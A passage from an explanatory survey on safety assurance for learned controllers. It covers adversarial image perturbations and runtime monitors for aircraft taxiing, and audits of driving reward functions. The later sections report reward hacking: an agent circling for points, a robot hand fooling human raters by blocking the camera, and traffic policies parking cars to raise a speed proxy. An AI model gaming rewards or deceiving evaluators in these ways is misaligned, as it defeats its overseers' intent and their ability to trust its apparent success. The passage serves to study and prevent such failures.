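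Very small changes to an image can also cause failures. Julian's team used adaptive stress testing to search for harmful changes of up to 3.5% of the brightness range in each pixel. They found a sequence of changes that steered the aircraft right, then sharply left and off the taxiway. The sequence worked only when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. Random changes of the same size never pushed the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centre, but larger random noise does affect steering. In a test described in *SAVER* (2024), an aircraft that started 5 metres off centre and received noisy images had less than a 90% chance of getting within 1 metre of the centre after taxiing 100 metres.

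### A proof for 200 metres of runway

Katz and colleagues proved that a small control network would keep the aircraft on the runway under certain conditions. They first trained a second network, called a generator, on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator draws a runway image for a given position and angle, and two more inputs vary details such as which part of a centreline dash is in view. They then joined the generator to the control network, making a single network that computes a steering angle from four numbers instead of 128 pixels.

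The team then divided the possible positions and angles into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the smallest and largest possible steering angles and used these to find every cell the aircraft could reach a moment later. By repeating this step, they showed that an aircraft starting on the runway and within 10 degrees of straight ahead would settle near the centre within 16 seconds.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz's team left other weather and times of day to future work, and many of the failures that Fremont's team found occurred in those conditions. An aircraft that relied on such a proof would therefore need to detect, while taxiing, whether the current image is of a kind the proof covers.

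### Three ways to score an image

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each image is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers can calculate the score in several ways.

One way to detect unfamiliar images is to measure reconstruction error. Developers train an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image x into a short code and a decoder rebuilds it as x̂. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the autoencoder must rely on regularities in its training images, such as straight white lines on grey tarmac. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of x and x̂. An image that breaks the regularities is usually distorted when rebuilt, so it scores high. Developers might set the threshold so that 1% of held-out ordinary images exceed it. The method can miss an unfamiliar image that is easy to rebuild, such as a nearly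 uniform grey one.

The monitor can also compare several networks, such as five copies of TaxiNet trained from different random starting weights. Training pushes the copies towards the same estimates on familiar images, but their estimates can differ widely on unfamiliar ones. If they put the aircraft at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 metres, the standard deviation is 0.06 metres. If the estimates are −1.2, 0.3, 0.8, 1.9 and 2.7 metres, it is 1.3 metres, and the monitor raises an alarm. This method fails when all the copies have learned the same shortcut and make the same mistake.

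Conformal prediction converts any such score into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. Developers set aside n ordinary images and score each one. For a new image with score s, the monitor computes

p = (1 + number of the n images that score s or more) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is at most a chosen level α. With 999 images set aside, of which four score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000. If α is 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm. As long as new images come from the same source as the ones set aside, the chance of a false alarm is at most α. The method gives no guarantee about how many unfamiliar images it will catch, which depends entirely on the score.

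Conformal prediction can also put a margin around the network's answer. If 95% of the errors on ordinary images are below 1.8 metres, the monitor reports the estimate plus or minus about 1.8 metres, and the aircraft slows down when that interval extends too far from the centre. The taxiing system in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) sorts distances into five ranges and angles into three, and for a system like that the method can return every range that remains plausible. But the 95% figure holds only for images like those used to calculate the margin, so it may fail in unfamiliar conditions, where a reliable margin is most important.

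### What the monitors caught

Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, fitted an autoencoder to a taxiing prototype, and it ran fast enough for use in real time. They scored the code instead of the rebuilt image. Training pushes the codes of ordinary images towards zero, so they defined

confidence = exp(−½ × average of the squared numbers in the code)

A code of all zeros gives a confidence of 1, and a code of all twos gives 0.14. The paper shows four examples: an ordinary view, the end of the runway, skid marks and the runway's edge. Confidence roughly matched how common each scene had been in training, but the paper reports no detection or false-alarm rates.

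In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) used a statistical model that predicts the network's error and becomes less certain on images unlike those it has learned from. They trained the network only on images taken in clear conditions at noon. The model's uncertainty rose in fog and at 6 p.m., as it should. It was also high for about the first 350 images of a clear run at noon, perhaps because the 600 images used to build the model covered that part of the run poorly.

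In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, the same researchers (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) measured detection rates for a different monitor. It combined 280 decision trees, which estimate the aircraft's position from the image, with an outlier detector, the network's latest estimates and a model of how the aircraft moves. The monitor raised an alarm if it calculated at least a 30% chance that the aircraft was more than 2 metres off centre.

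| Network's training conditions | Test conditions | Real violations the network recognised | Real violations the monitor recognised | Safe cases the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 2% |
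| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 20% |

Under midday cloud, the monitor almost always detected that the aircraft was too far out, while the network almost never did. But the monitor may have had better data. The team built it from about 37,000 images taken in the networks' training conditions, and if these included overcast afternoons, the monitor's data covered cloud that the second network's training data did not. The monitor also provides a second check on position, so its success is only partly evidence that it can detect unfamiliar images.

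Păsăreanu's team monitored the network's internal activity instead. They extracted rules that link patterns in its last layers to large errors, and rejected any image that matched a rule. The monitor accepted 82% of images. The network predicted the correct range of angles for 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images. Based on the published counts, the monitor rejected about 34% of the images the network got wrong and 11% of those it got right.

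### Slowing, stopping or taking another image

Asaadi and colleagues' monitor could command the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. They chose the 30% threshold with their industrial partner to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the risk of stopping too often.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a design from the aerospace company Collins with the same three responses. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. To keep the aircraft safe, the design checks its position with GPS, with conventional software that finds the painted line, or with motion sensors if both of those are unavailable, rather than relying on novelty detection. A separate monitor checks whether images resemble the training data, and the aircraft uses the result to resume after slowing or stopping. When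 Cofer's team deliberately trained a network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

In the design that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed, the aircraft takes another image after a rejection and aborts after a set number of rejections in a row, which is ten in their model. The model treats each image as an independent draw with a 17.9% chance of rejection, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if fog causes the first rejection, the next nine images will probably show fog too. The aircraft would abort far more often than the model predicts, although stopping in fog may be the right response.

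### One true alarm in 527

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. The probability that an alarm is true is

0.95 × 0.0001 / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0019

or about one in 527. Out of ten million frames, 1,000 are unfamiliar and the detector catches 950 of them, but it also flags 499,950 ordinary frames. At one image a second, as in Julian's tests, the aircraft would get a false alarm every 20 seconds. An aircraft that stopped each time would be useless, and a crew that got so many false alarms would probably start to ignore them. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could flag only about one ordinary frame in 10,500.

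The usual research measures do not show this problem because they do not depend on how rare unfamiliar images are. One is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images, which is 5% here. Another is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99, which sounds excellent.

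Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If frames were independent, only one in 8,000 runs of three ordinary frames would trigger the monitor, compared with 86% of runs of three unfamiliar frames. But successive frames are very similar, so a harmless oddity such as worn paint could set off several alarms in a row.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A monitor can correctly flag an image as unfamiliar even when the image poses no danger. Byun and Rayadurgam present skid marks as a corner case for their monitor to flag. Fremont's team added tyre marks to the simulated runway but dropped them from the study because they had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. The two teams may have used different networks, but the results suggest that some of the monitor's correct detections would have stopped the aircraft unnecessarily.

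The opposite mistake, accepting an image that should be flagged, is more dangerous. The image at the runway crossing contains tarmac and white paint like every other image, and only their arrangement is new, so a score based on brightness or texture might not change much. The images that steered Julian's aircraft off the taxiway differed from ordinary ones by at most 3.5% in any pixel, so a detector might well accept them.

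Even an accurate output can be unsafe. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, give the example of a lane-keeping car that correctly measures its distance from lane markings that roadworks have made invalid. A monitor for measurement errors would not detect any in this case.

### Why detection is not learnable in general

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that some of these limits do not depend on the detector's design. They study methods that train only on labelled ordinary data and must then both classify ordinary inputs and reject unfamiliar ones. They call the problem learnable if, as the training data grow, a method's expected error approaches the lowest that its family of detectors can achieve. This must happen at a guaranteed rate for every allowed pair of ordinary and unfamiliar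 distributions.

If the two distributions may overlap, the problem is not learnable, except for trivial families of detectors. For example, at each of two imaginary airports, 60% of frames are ordinary, and half of those show mist. The other 40% are unfamiliar, and all of them show snow at the first airport and smoke that looks exactly like mist at the second. The ordinary training data are identical, so a detector trained on them must treat misty frames the same way at both.

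| Treatment of misty frames | Errors at the snowy airport | Errors at the smoky airport |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0% | 40% |
| Reject | 30% | 30% |

Accepting mist is best at the snowy airport, and rejecting it is best at the smoky one. Whichever rule the detector follows, it will do at least 10 points worse than the best rule at one of the airports, and additional ordinary images will not help.

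Even without overlap, the problem remains unlearnable if the family of detectors has limited capacity (a finite VC dimension) and can accept infinitely many different inputs. Fang's team also proved positive results, including that detection without overlap is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the networks are large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but even an 8 by 16 image with 256 shades of grey has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions, so the result is of little practical help. The theorems do not rule out a detector that works well on particular kinds of novelty, such as fog, that developers have chosen and tested.

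### Runway monitors in 2026

Recent results on a related task are still modest. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The network was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 simulated images of runways it had not trained on.

| What the monitor checks | Share of the network's errors caught | Share of all images wrongly rejected |
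|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's position and angle, from other sensors | 23% | 16% |
| Brightness, colour saturation and detail of the image | 20% | 15% |
| Activity inside the network | 20% | 7% |
| All three | 48% | 31% |

The combined monitors missed half the errors, and only about a quarter of their rejections were correct.

The team then deliberately damaged the images. With light pixel noise, the network was right on 68% of images, but the monitor of image properties rejected nearly all of them. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the same monitor caught about one error in six. The monitor of internal activity did worse on most of the damaged images and caught 6% of errors under the heaviest noise. Dario and colleagues chose simple methods for some of these checks, so better ones may exist. They conclude that their monitors reject too many good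 images for use in safety-critical systems.

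## An audit of reward functions written for self-driving cars

A developer who trains a driving policy by reinforcement learning can check the reward function for mistakes before training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) did this for published research on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. Of the nine reward functions they could score, seven gave more reward to a car that crashed halfway through its trip than to one that stayed parked. The other two ranked those outcomes correctly, but still favoured driving over parking for a car that crashed once per kilometre. The audit was first posted in 2021, and several newer reward functions have the same weakness.

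### Ten reconstructed reward functions

The team collected 19 papers, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the top robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in automated driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, time step, discount factor (how much less a later reward counts) and rules for ending an episode, which is one simulated trip. The team had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

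Most of the rewards are sums of terms for progress or speed, smooth driving, lane position, elapsed time and collisions. The paper that introduced the CARLA simulator used

reward per step = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is the progress along the route in metres and Δv is the change in speed in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage, and Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the other lane. If damage runs from 0 to 1, as Knox's team interprets it, wrecking the car cancels the reward for moving 0.02 millimetres along the route.

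### A crash, a parked car and a finished trip

Almost everyone would rank a finished trip above staying parked, and staying parked above driving halfway and crashing. To check whether a reward function produces the same ranking, Knox and colleagues added up the rewards for each outcome, a total called the return.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Finished trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
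| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, following turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town, preset target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town, high-level manoeuvres | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Highway with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For the crash among pedestrians, the paper prints −515.71, but its own formula gives about −2,342, which also matches its later results.)

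Only the top two rows have the right order. The tenth reward is missing because collisions seem impossible in its task. The racing game is a special case too, since a video-game car doesn't have to meet real safety standards.

The other rewards fail because good driving earns reward at every time step, while a crash incurs a fixed penalty only once. In the roundabout task, a car at the ideal speed earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second, so it makes up the 10-point collision penalty in about 0.2 seconds.

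These returns are estimates. The team usually assumed a trip of one kilometre where a paper did not give the length. They also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. The ranking often does not depend on these assumptions. In the roundabout task, for example, a parked car loses 50 points for running out of time, so it ranks below a car that crashes at once and leaves its lane, which loses 11.

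### How many crashes a reward tolerates

A reward can rank the three outcomes correctly and still treat crashes too lightly. Suppose a car finishes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Write G for the return. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

p × G(finished) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(finished) − G(crash)]

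The number of finished trips per crash at that point is p / (1 − p), which simplifies to

[G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(finished) − G(parked)]

The reward for the intersection task deducts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, deducts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. A parked car runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps, for a return of −1. A car that crosses in 4 seconds gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and one that crashes after 2 seconds gets −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. Trying to cross therefore has the same expected return as staying parked when the probability of success is p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835, or 9.1 / 1.8, about five, finished trips per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so if the trip that ends in the crash counts as half a crossing, the car drives 5.56 × 0.02 = 0.11 km per collision.

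For comparison with human drivers, Knox and colleagues used US crash rates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). They estimated the crash rate for drunk drivers by assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37.

| Reward function or driver | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|
| Intersection reward, at indifference | 0.11 |
| Pedestrian reward, at indifference | 1.02 |
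| Drunk driver aged 16 to 17 | about 3,000 |
| Average driver aged 16 to 17 | 112,000 |
| Average driver aged 50 to 59 | 511,000 |

The comparison is rough, because the human figures leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police and because intersections are more dangerous than the average stretch of road. But neither problem comes close to explaining the millionfold gap between the figures for the intersection reward and an ordinary teenager.

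The intersection reward has a bonus of 1 and a collision penalty of 10. The penalty would have to be about 10 million to make driving worthwhile only for a car at least as safe as a teenager, because matching a teenager's record takes 5.6 million finished crossings per crash, and each crossing is worth 1.8 points more than staying parked. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that developers set collision penalties by hand, and that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 defines safety in a way they could apply to a reward.

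The main objection to such a large penalty is that the car would never learn to drive. An untrained policy crashes often, so it would quickly learn to stay still. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this outcome for baselines whose rewards only penalise collisions. Their policies settle at close to zero speed. Knox's team replies that developers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. The team did not test either approach.

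### Extra terms that guide learning

An untrained system may never complete a journey safely, so a reward for arriving safely gives it almost no guidance. Developers therefore add terms for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and thought two more arguably did. The extra terms rewarded cars for overtaking, for example, or penalised them for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane or turning the steering wheel.

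Shaping terms can change which behaviour is best. A penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car moves over to give an unsteady pedestrian more room. The racing-game paper reports that its cars did not take the best line, partly because the reward favoured the middle of the track. Of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping, none separated the shaping terms from the true reward.

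Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the condition under which shaping is harmless. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each situation s a number. When the car moves from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the terms added over a trip from s₀ to s_T cancel in pairs, leaving Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the car does in between. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same cancellation works with discounting. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added term can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

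Suppose a reward deducts 1 point per step for each metre the car is from the centre of its lane. A car that moves over by a metre for 50 steps to pass a cyclist loses 50 points. If the reward instead uses the potential Φ = −(distance from the centre), with γ = 1, the car loses 1 point when it moves out and regains it when it returns. The car still receives an immediate signal about its position, but passing the cyclist results in no net deduction.

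The condition also prevents a car from accumulating reward by driving in circles. If a reward function gives credit for every metre gained towards the goal and deducts nothing for metres lost, a car can accumulate reward indefinitely by driving in a loop. A simulated bicycle in an early experiment learned to do this. With a potential, the deductions for moving away from the goal cancel the gains.

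Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several common learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each situation is. It gives the learner a head start without changing the goal, but few developers seem to use it. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping terms, which are not guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged.

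### Missing terms and trial and error

Knox and colleagues also looked for outcomes that the rewards leave out. They listed eight that matter in driving, including fuel use, obeying the law, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience, and judged that each of the ten rewards left out at least one. They admit that this check is subjective. In a related check, they looked for terms that count the same outcome twice, such as a collision penalty alongside a charge for repairs.

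Even an obvious reward term can be hard to get right. If the reward for progress is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway earns the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although the researchers would much prefer to ride in the second.

All eight research teams that described their design process used trial and error. They trained a policy, adjusted the reward when they disliked something about the policy's behaviour, and retrained it. Knox's team warns that this can over-fit the reward to one learning algorithm, one set of tests and one length of training. A developer who tunes the reward on short runs and then trains the final policy for much longer may get behaviour that never appeared during tuning.

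As an alternative to tuning weights by feel, the team suggests giving every outcome a monetary value so that developers can add the amounts. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. But some outcomes, such as frightening a passenger, have no established monetary value.

### A flawed reward and a hacked one

The audit found flawed reward functions but mostly did not find reward hacking. The seven failing rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' terms because they rank a crash above staying parked, which anyone can check from the formulas. Reward hacking also requires a trained policy that exploits the flaw, and Knox's team trained none.

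A flaw in a reward function may do no harm. A finished trip scores highest under all nine rewards, so a car that could always finish safely would have no reason to crash. The flaw matters when the car has to weigh a risk, such as whether to pull out into a small gap. Many policies in the audited papers crashed often, but most of the papers that used reward shaping did not report the policies' returns, so readers cannot tell whether those policies crashed because they had learned badly or because the reward penalized crashes too lightly.

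The reward in the "preset target speed" row later led to a clear case of reward hacking. It gives up to 1 point per step for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. A car that waits 60 seconds at a red light therefore gets 600 points, the same as for driving half a kilometre at 30 km/h, without the risk of a crash. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained policies on a popular descendant of this reward, called Roach. Some learned to stay stopped through short green lights and wait for the next red one. Many of these policies eventually stopped doing this, but they still approached green lights unusually slowly.

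Knox and colleagues do not like the term "reward hacking", because it implies that the learner is at fault for correctly optimising a bad formula. They found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, and suspect that trial and error had removed any. Subtler loopholes are harder to spot by watching a car. They suggest taking a recorded trip with some undesirable behaviour, editing out that behaviour and calculating the return for both versions. If the original trip scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

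### Ending the episode at a crash

Six of the seven failing rewards fail even though the episode ends at a crash, as it usually does in a simulator. The calculated returns already include the loss of any reward the car could have earned afterwards. Losing the second half of a trip makes a crash worse than finishing, but not worse than never setting off. If the reward deducts points for every second, ending the episode early can even be an advantage.

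Jaeger's team deliberately relies on ending the episode to discourage collisions. Their reward gives up to 100 points, in proportion to how much of the route the car completes. A collision ends the episode and deducts 1 point. This reward fails Knox's test because a crash halfway scores 49 and staying parked scores 0. The team keeps the deduction small so that an agent early in training is not punished for starting to drive.

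The resulting policy nevertheless drives much better than earlier ones trained by reinforcement learning. Given full knowledge of the simulated traffic, it scored 64 out of 100 on a set of long CARLA routes, compared with 22 for Roach. This is probably because the reward gives a car already on the road little to gain from taking risks. Apart from the effect of discounting, a careful trip and a hurried one both earn 100 points, and the car cannot keep earning points at red lights. The failed test would matter more when deciding whether to drive at all, for example in thick fog. Under this reward, setting off always scores better than not driving, even if the car is certain to crash halfway.

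Another reply is that rules outside the policy, such as a governor or automatic emergency braking, can prevent the harm. If the rules are reliable, the policy's own tolerance for crashes matters less. But Uber's safeguards did not prevent the crash in Tempe. Also, if the governor is active during training and the reward does not penalize its interventions, training does not discourage the policy from entering situations in which only the governor prevents a crash.

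### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Many recent reward functions contain the same components as the audited ones. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up progress, speed, distance from the lane centre and a final bonus or penalty. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If those were the only two terms, a car that had five such collisions for every three arrivals would score zero, the same as a parked car. The full reward has other terms, and methods of this kind often limit risk outside the reward as well.

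*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) assigns a reward of −10 to both a collision and a "dangerous stoppage". A car that earns a few points and then crashes can therefore outscore one that stops dangerously at the start.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added terms for risky situations to the reward function, so that a near miss no longer scores the same as safe driving. In dense simulated traffic, this cut the collision rate from about 62% to 39%, which is still very high.

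Other developers train directly on a benchmark's score. *DriveReward* (2026) describes rewards based on the NAVSIM score, which passes Knox's first test. A parked car with full marks for comfort and time-to-collision scores 7/12, a perfect plan scores 1 and a crash scores 0. The indifference point is p = 7/12, so an otherwise perfect plan with a 42% chance of a collision is worth as much as staying parked.

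Adding shaping terms to this score has brought little benefit. In *CARE-Drive* (2026), an extra reward for progress raised the test score by 0.1 points out of 100, and doubling its weight removed the gain. When *HAD* (2026) added a reward for staying close to a reference path, the score fell from 87.8 to 86.9. However, the researchers measured success with a newer version of the same score, so these results cannot reveal flaws in the score.

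Some developers now look for loopholes before they train. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a score that compares a planned path with up to three human-rated paths. The score checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so a policy could swerve in between without losing points. It also counts only the best match, so a policy could over-fit to whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy. For training, the researchers checked the position every second and combined all the rated paths with fixed weights.

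### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write reward functions as code and revise them based on how the trained policies behave. *REvolve* (2024) does this for driving with GPT-4 and human feedback, and *LearningFlow* (2025) uses several language-model agents to revise the reward during training. Because a model can produce dozens of candidates and training a policy on each one takes a lot of compute, checks that need no training become more useful.

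Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, built such a check into a system for a racing game. Peter Stone, one of the authors of the Knox audit, also worked on it. The system keeps a collection of pairs of driving clips and a record of which clip in each pair is better. If a candidate reward agrees with P of the n recorded preferences, its score is

σ = (2P − n) / n

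A reward that agrees on 17 of 20 pairs scores 0.7, and one that agrees on half of them scores 0, the score expected by chance. This scoring automates Knox's ranking test, using many pairs of clips instead of one crash and one parked car. The system trains policies only on the highest-scoring candidates. The final policies were competitive with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing policy trained on a reward that experts had refined by hand over a long period.

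The check is only as reliable as the recorded preferences. In Ma's system, a model generates these preferences from the clips, and none are available in the first round. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a similar score based on human preferences and warns that the score can mislead developers if people's stated preferences do not match what they want.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows how a flawed benchmark can give high scores to bad behaviour. It compares methods in which language models write rewards for simulated robots, and two of its authors rated the resulting behaviour. On a set of humanoid tasks, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that scored about as well on walking and crawling by hopping backwards or rocking in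 place. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study was small and did not involve driving, but a driving benchmark could have similar flaws.

In some systems, a model produces the reward directly instead of through code. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) bases part of its reward on how closely a camera image matches written descriptions of safe and dangerous situations. Nobody can find a missing term or a small collision penalty by reading such a reward. Developers can still run Knox's ranking and indifference tests on it, because those tests need only the returns for a crash, a parked car and a finished trip.

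## Traffic controllers trained on the wrong reward

Two early demonstrations, unlike Knox's audit, showed trained agents exploiting flawed rewards. In one, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course instead of for progress towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

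A year later, a policy exploited a learned reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people which of two short clips came closer to the goal, trained a network to predict their answers, and used its predictions as the reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

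### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the problem systematically. They trained policies on nine proxy rewards in four simulators and scored them on true rewards that played no part in training. The policies controlled some of the cars in road traffic, set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The proxies contained three kinds of error:

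- **Wrong weights:** the proxy measures the right things but balances them badly, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little.
- **Wrong concept:** the proxy uses a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time.
- **Wrong scope:** the proxy covers only some places or times. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

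The last two columns show whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether it fell suddenly.

| Task | Proxy reward | Error | Fell | Suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
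| COVID | Penalises illness too little | Weights | No | – |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Weights | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Concept | No | – |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Some of the researchers' choices of true reward are debatable. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar further but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. Pan's team counts this as a failure because its true reward is the cost to a patient with little money. In its version of the task, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead makes health the true reward and uses a proxy that puts saving money first.

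### Parking on the ramp

In the traffic task, cars from a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. Simulated human drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get close to the car ahead. The policy sets the acceleration of the cars it controls, based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly in front and behind. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all vehicles.

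Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp instead. The average speed rose because the highway traffic no longer had to make room, but the people in the stopped cars did not reach their destinations.

An invented example shows why parking a car on the ramp can raise the proxy, average speed. Ten cars each have 1 kilometre to go, nine on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all ten average 15 metres per second and arrive in 67 seconds. If it stays put, the other nine drive at 20 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. The average speed of all ten rises to 18 metres per second, but the tenth car never arrives. Even if the simulation ends after 300 seconds and counts that as the tenth car's commute, the average commute is (9 × 50 + 300) / 10, or 75 seconds. With these speeds, parking raises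 the proxy whenever it holds back less than a quarter of the cars.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee, Bayen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on a real highway in which 100 automated cars used similar controllers, trained by reinforcement learning, to smooth the surrounding traffic.

### Stronger agents, lower true reward

Pan's team made the agents more capable in four ways, one of which was increasing the number of weights in the network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

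When a Riverraid agent trained for longer on the proxy reward that penalised jerky movement too little, the proxy and true rewards both rose at first, but then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. The table lists this proxy as harmless, apparently because the problem did not appear with larger networks, so varying only network size would have missed it.

When the policy in the traffic task could choose accelerations in finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell, so a developer watching the proxy would not have noticed the drop. Better information had a similar but weaker effect in the COVID task, where more testing for infections slightly lowered the true reward.

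Checking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards would not have exposed most of the bad proxies either. Pan's team measured it over 30 runs, early in training and again at the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower after training but usually still clearly positive, even where reward hacking occurred. Among the tasks they checked, it was negative only when average speed replaced commute time at the merge.

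### Why extrapolation misses the collapse

In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, because the policy had switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and found little warning of it in the results from smaller networks.

In the ten-car example, suppose small networks merge more and more smoothly, raising the average speed from 14 to 16 metres per second and cutting the average commute from 71 to 63 seconds. Extending that trend to 18 metres per second gives a predicted average commute of 56 seconds. But the policy that reaches 18 does so by parking a car, and its average commute is at least 75 seconds. The earlier results give no sign of this because none of the weaker policies parks a car.

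Measuring commute times at every network size would reveal the collapse, but only after someone had trained a network large enough to cause it. Outside a simulator, the true reward may be measurable only occasionally or not at all. All four sudden drops occurred in the traffic and COVID simulators, so it is unclear how common they are elsewhere.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

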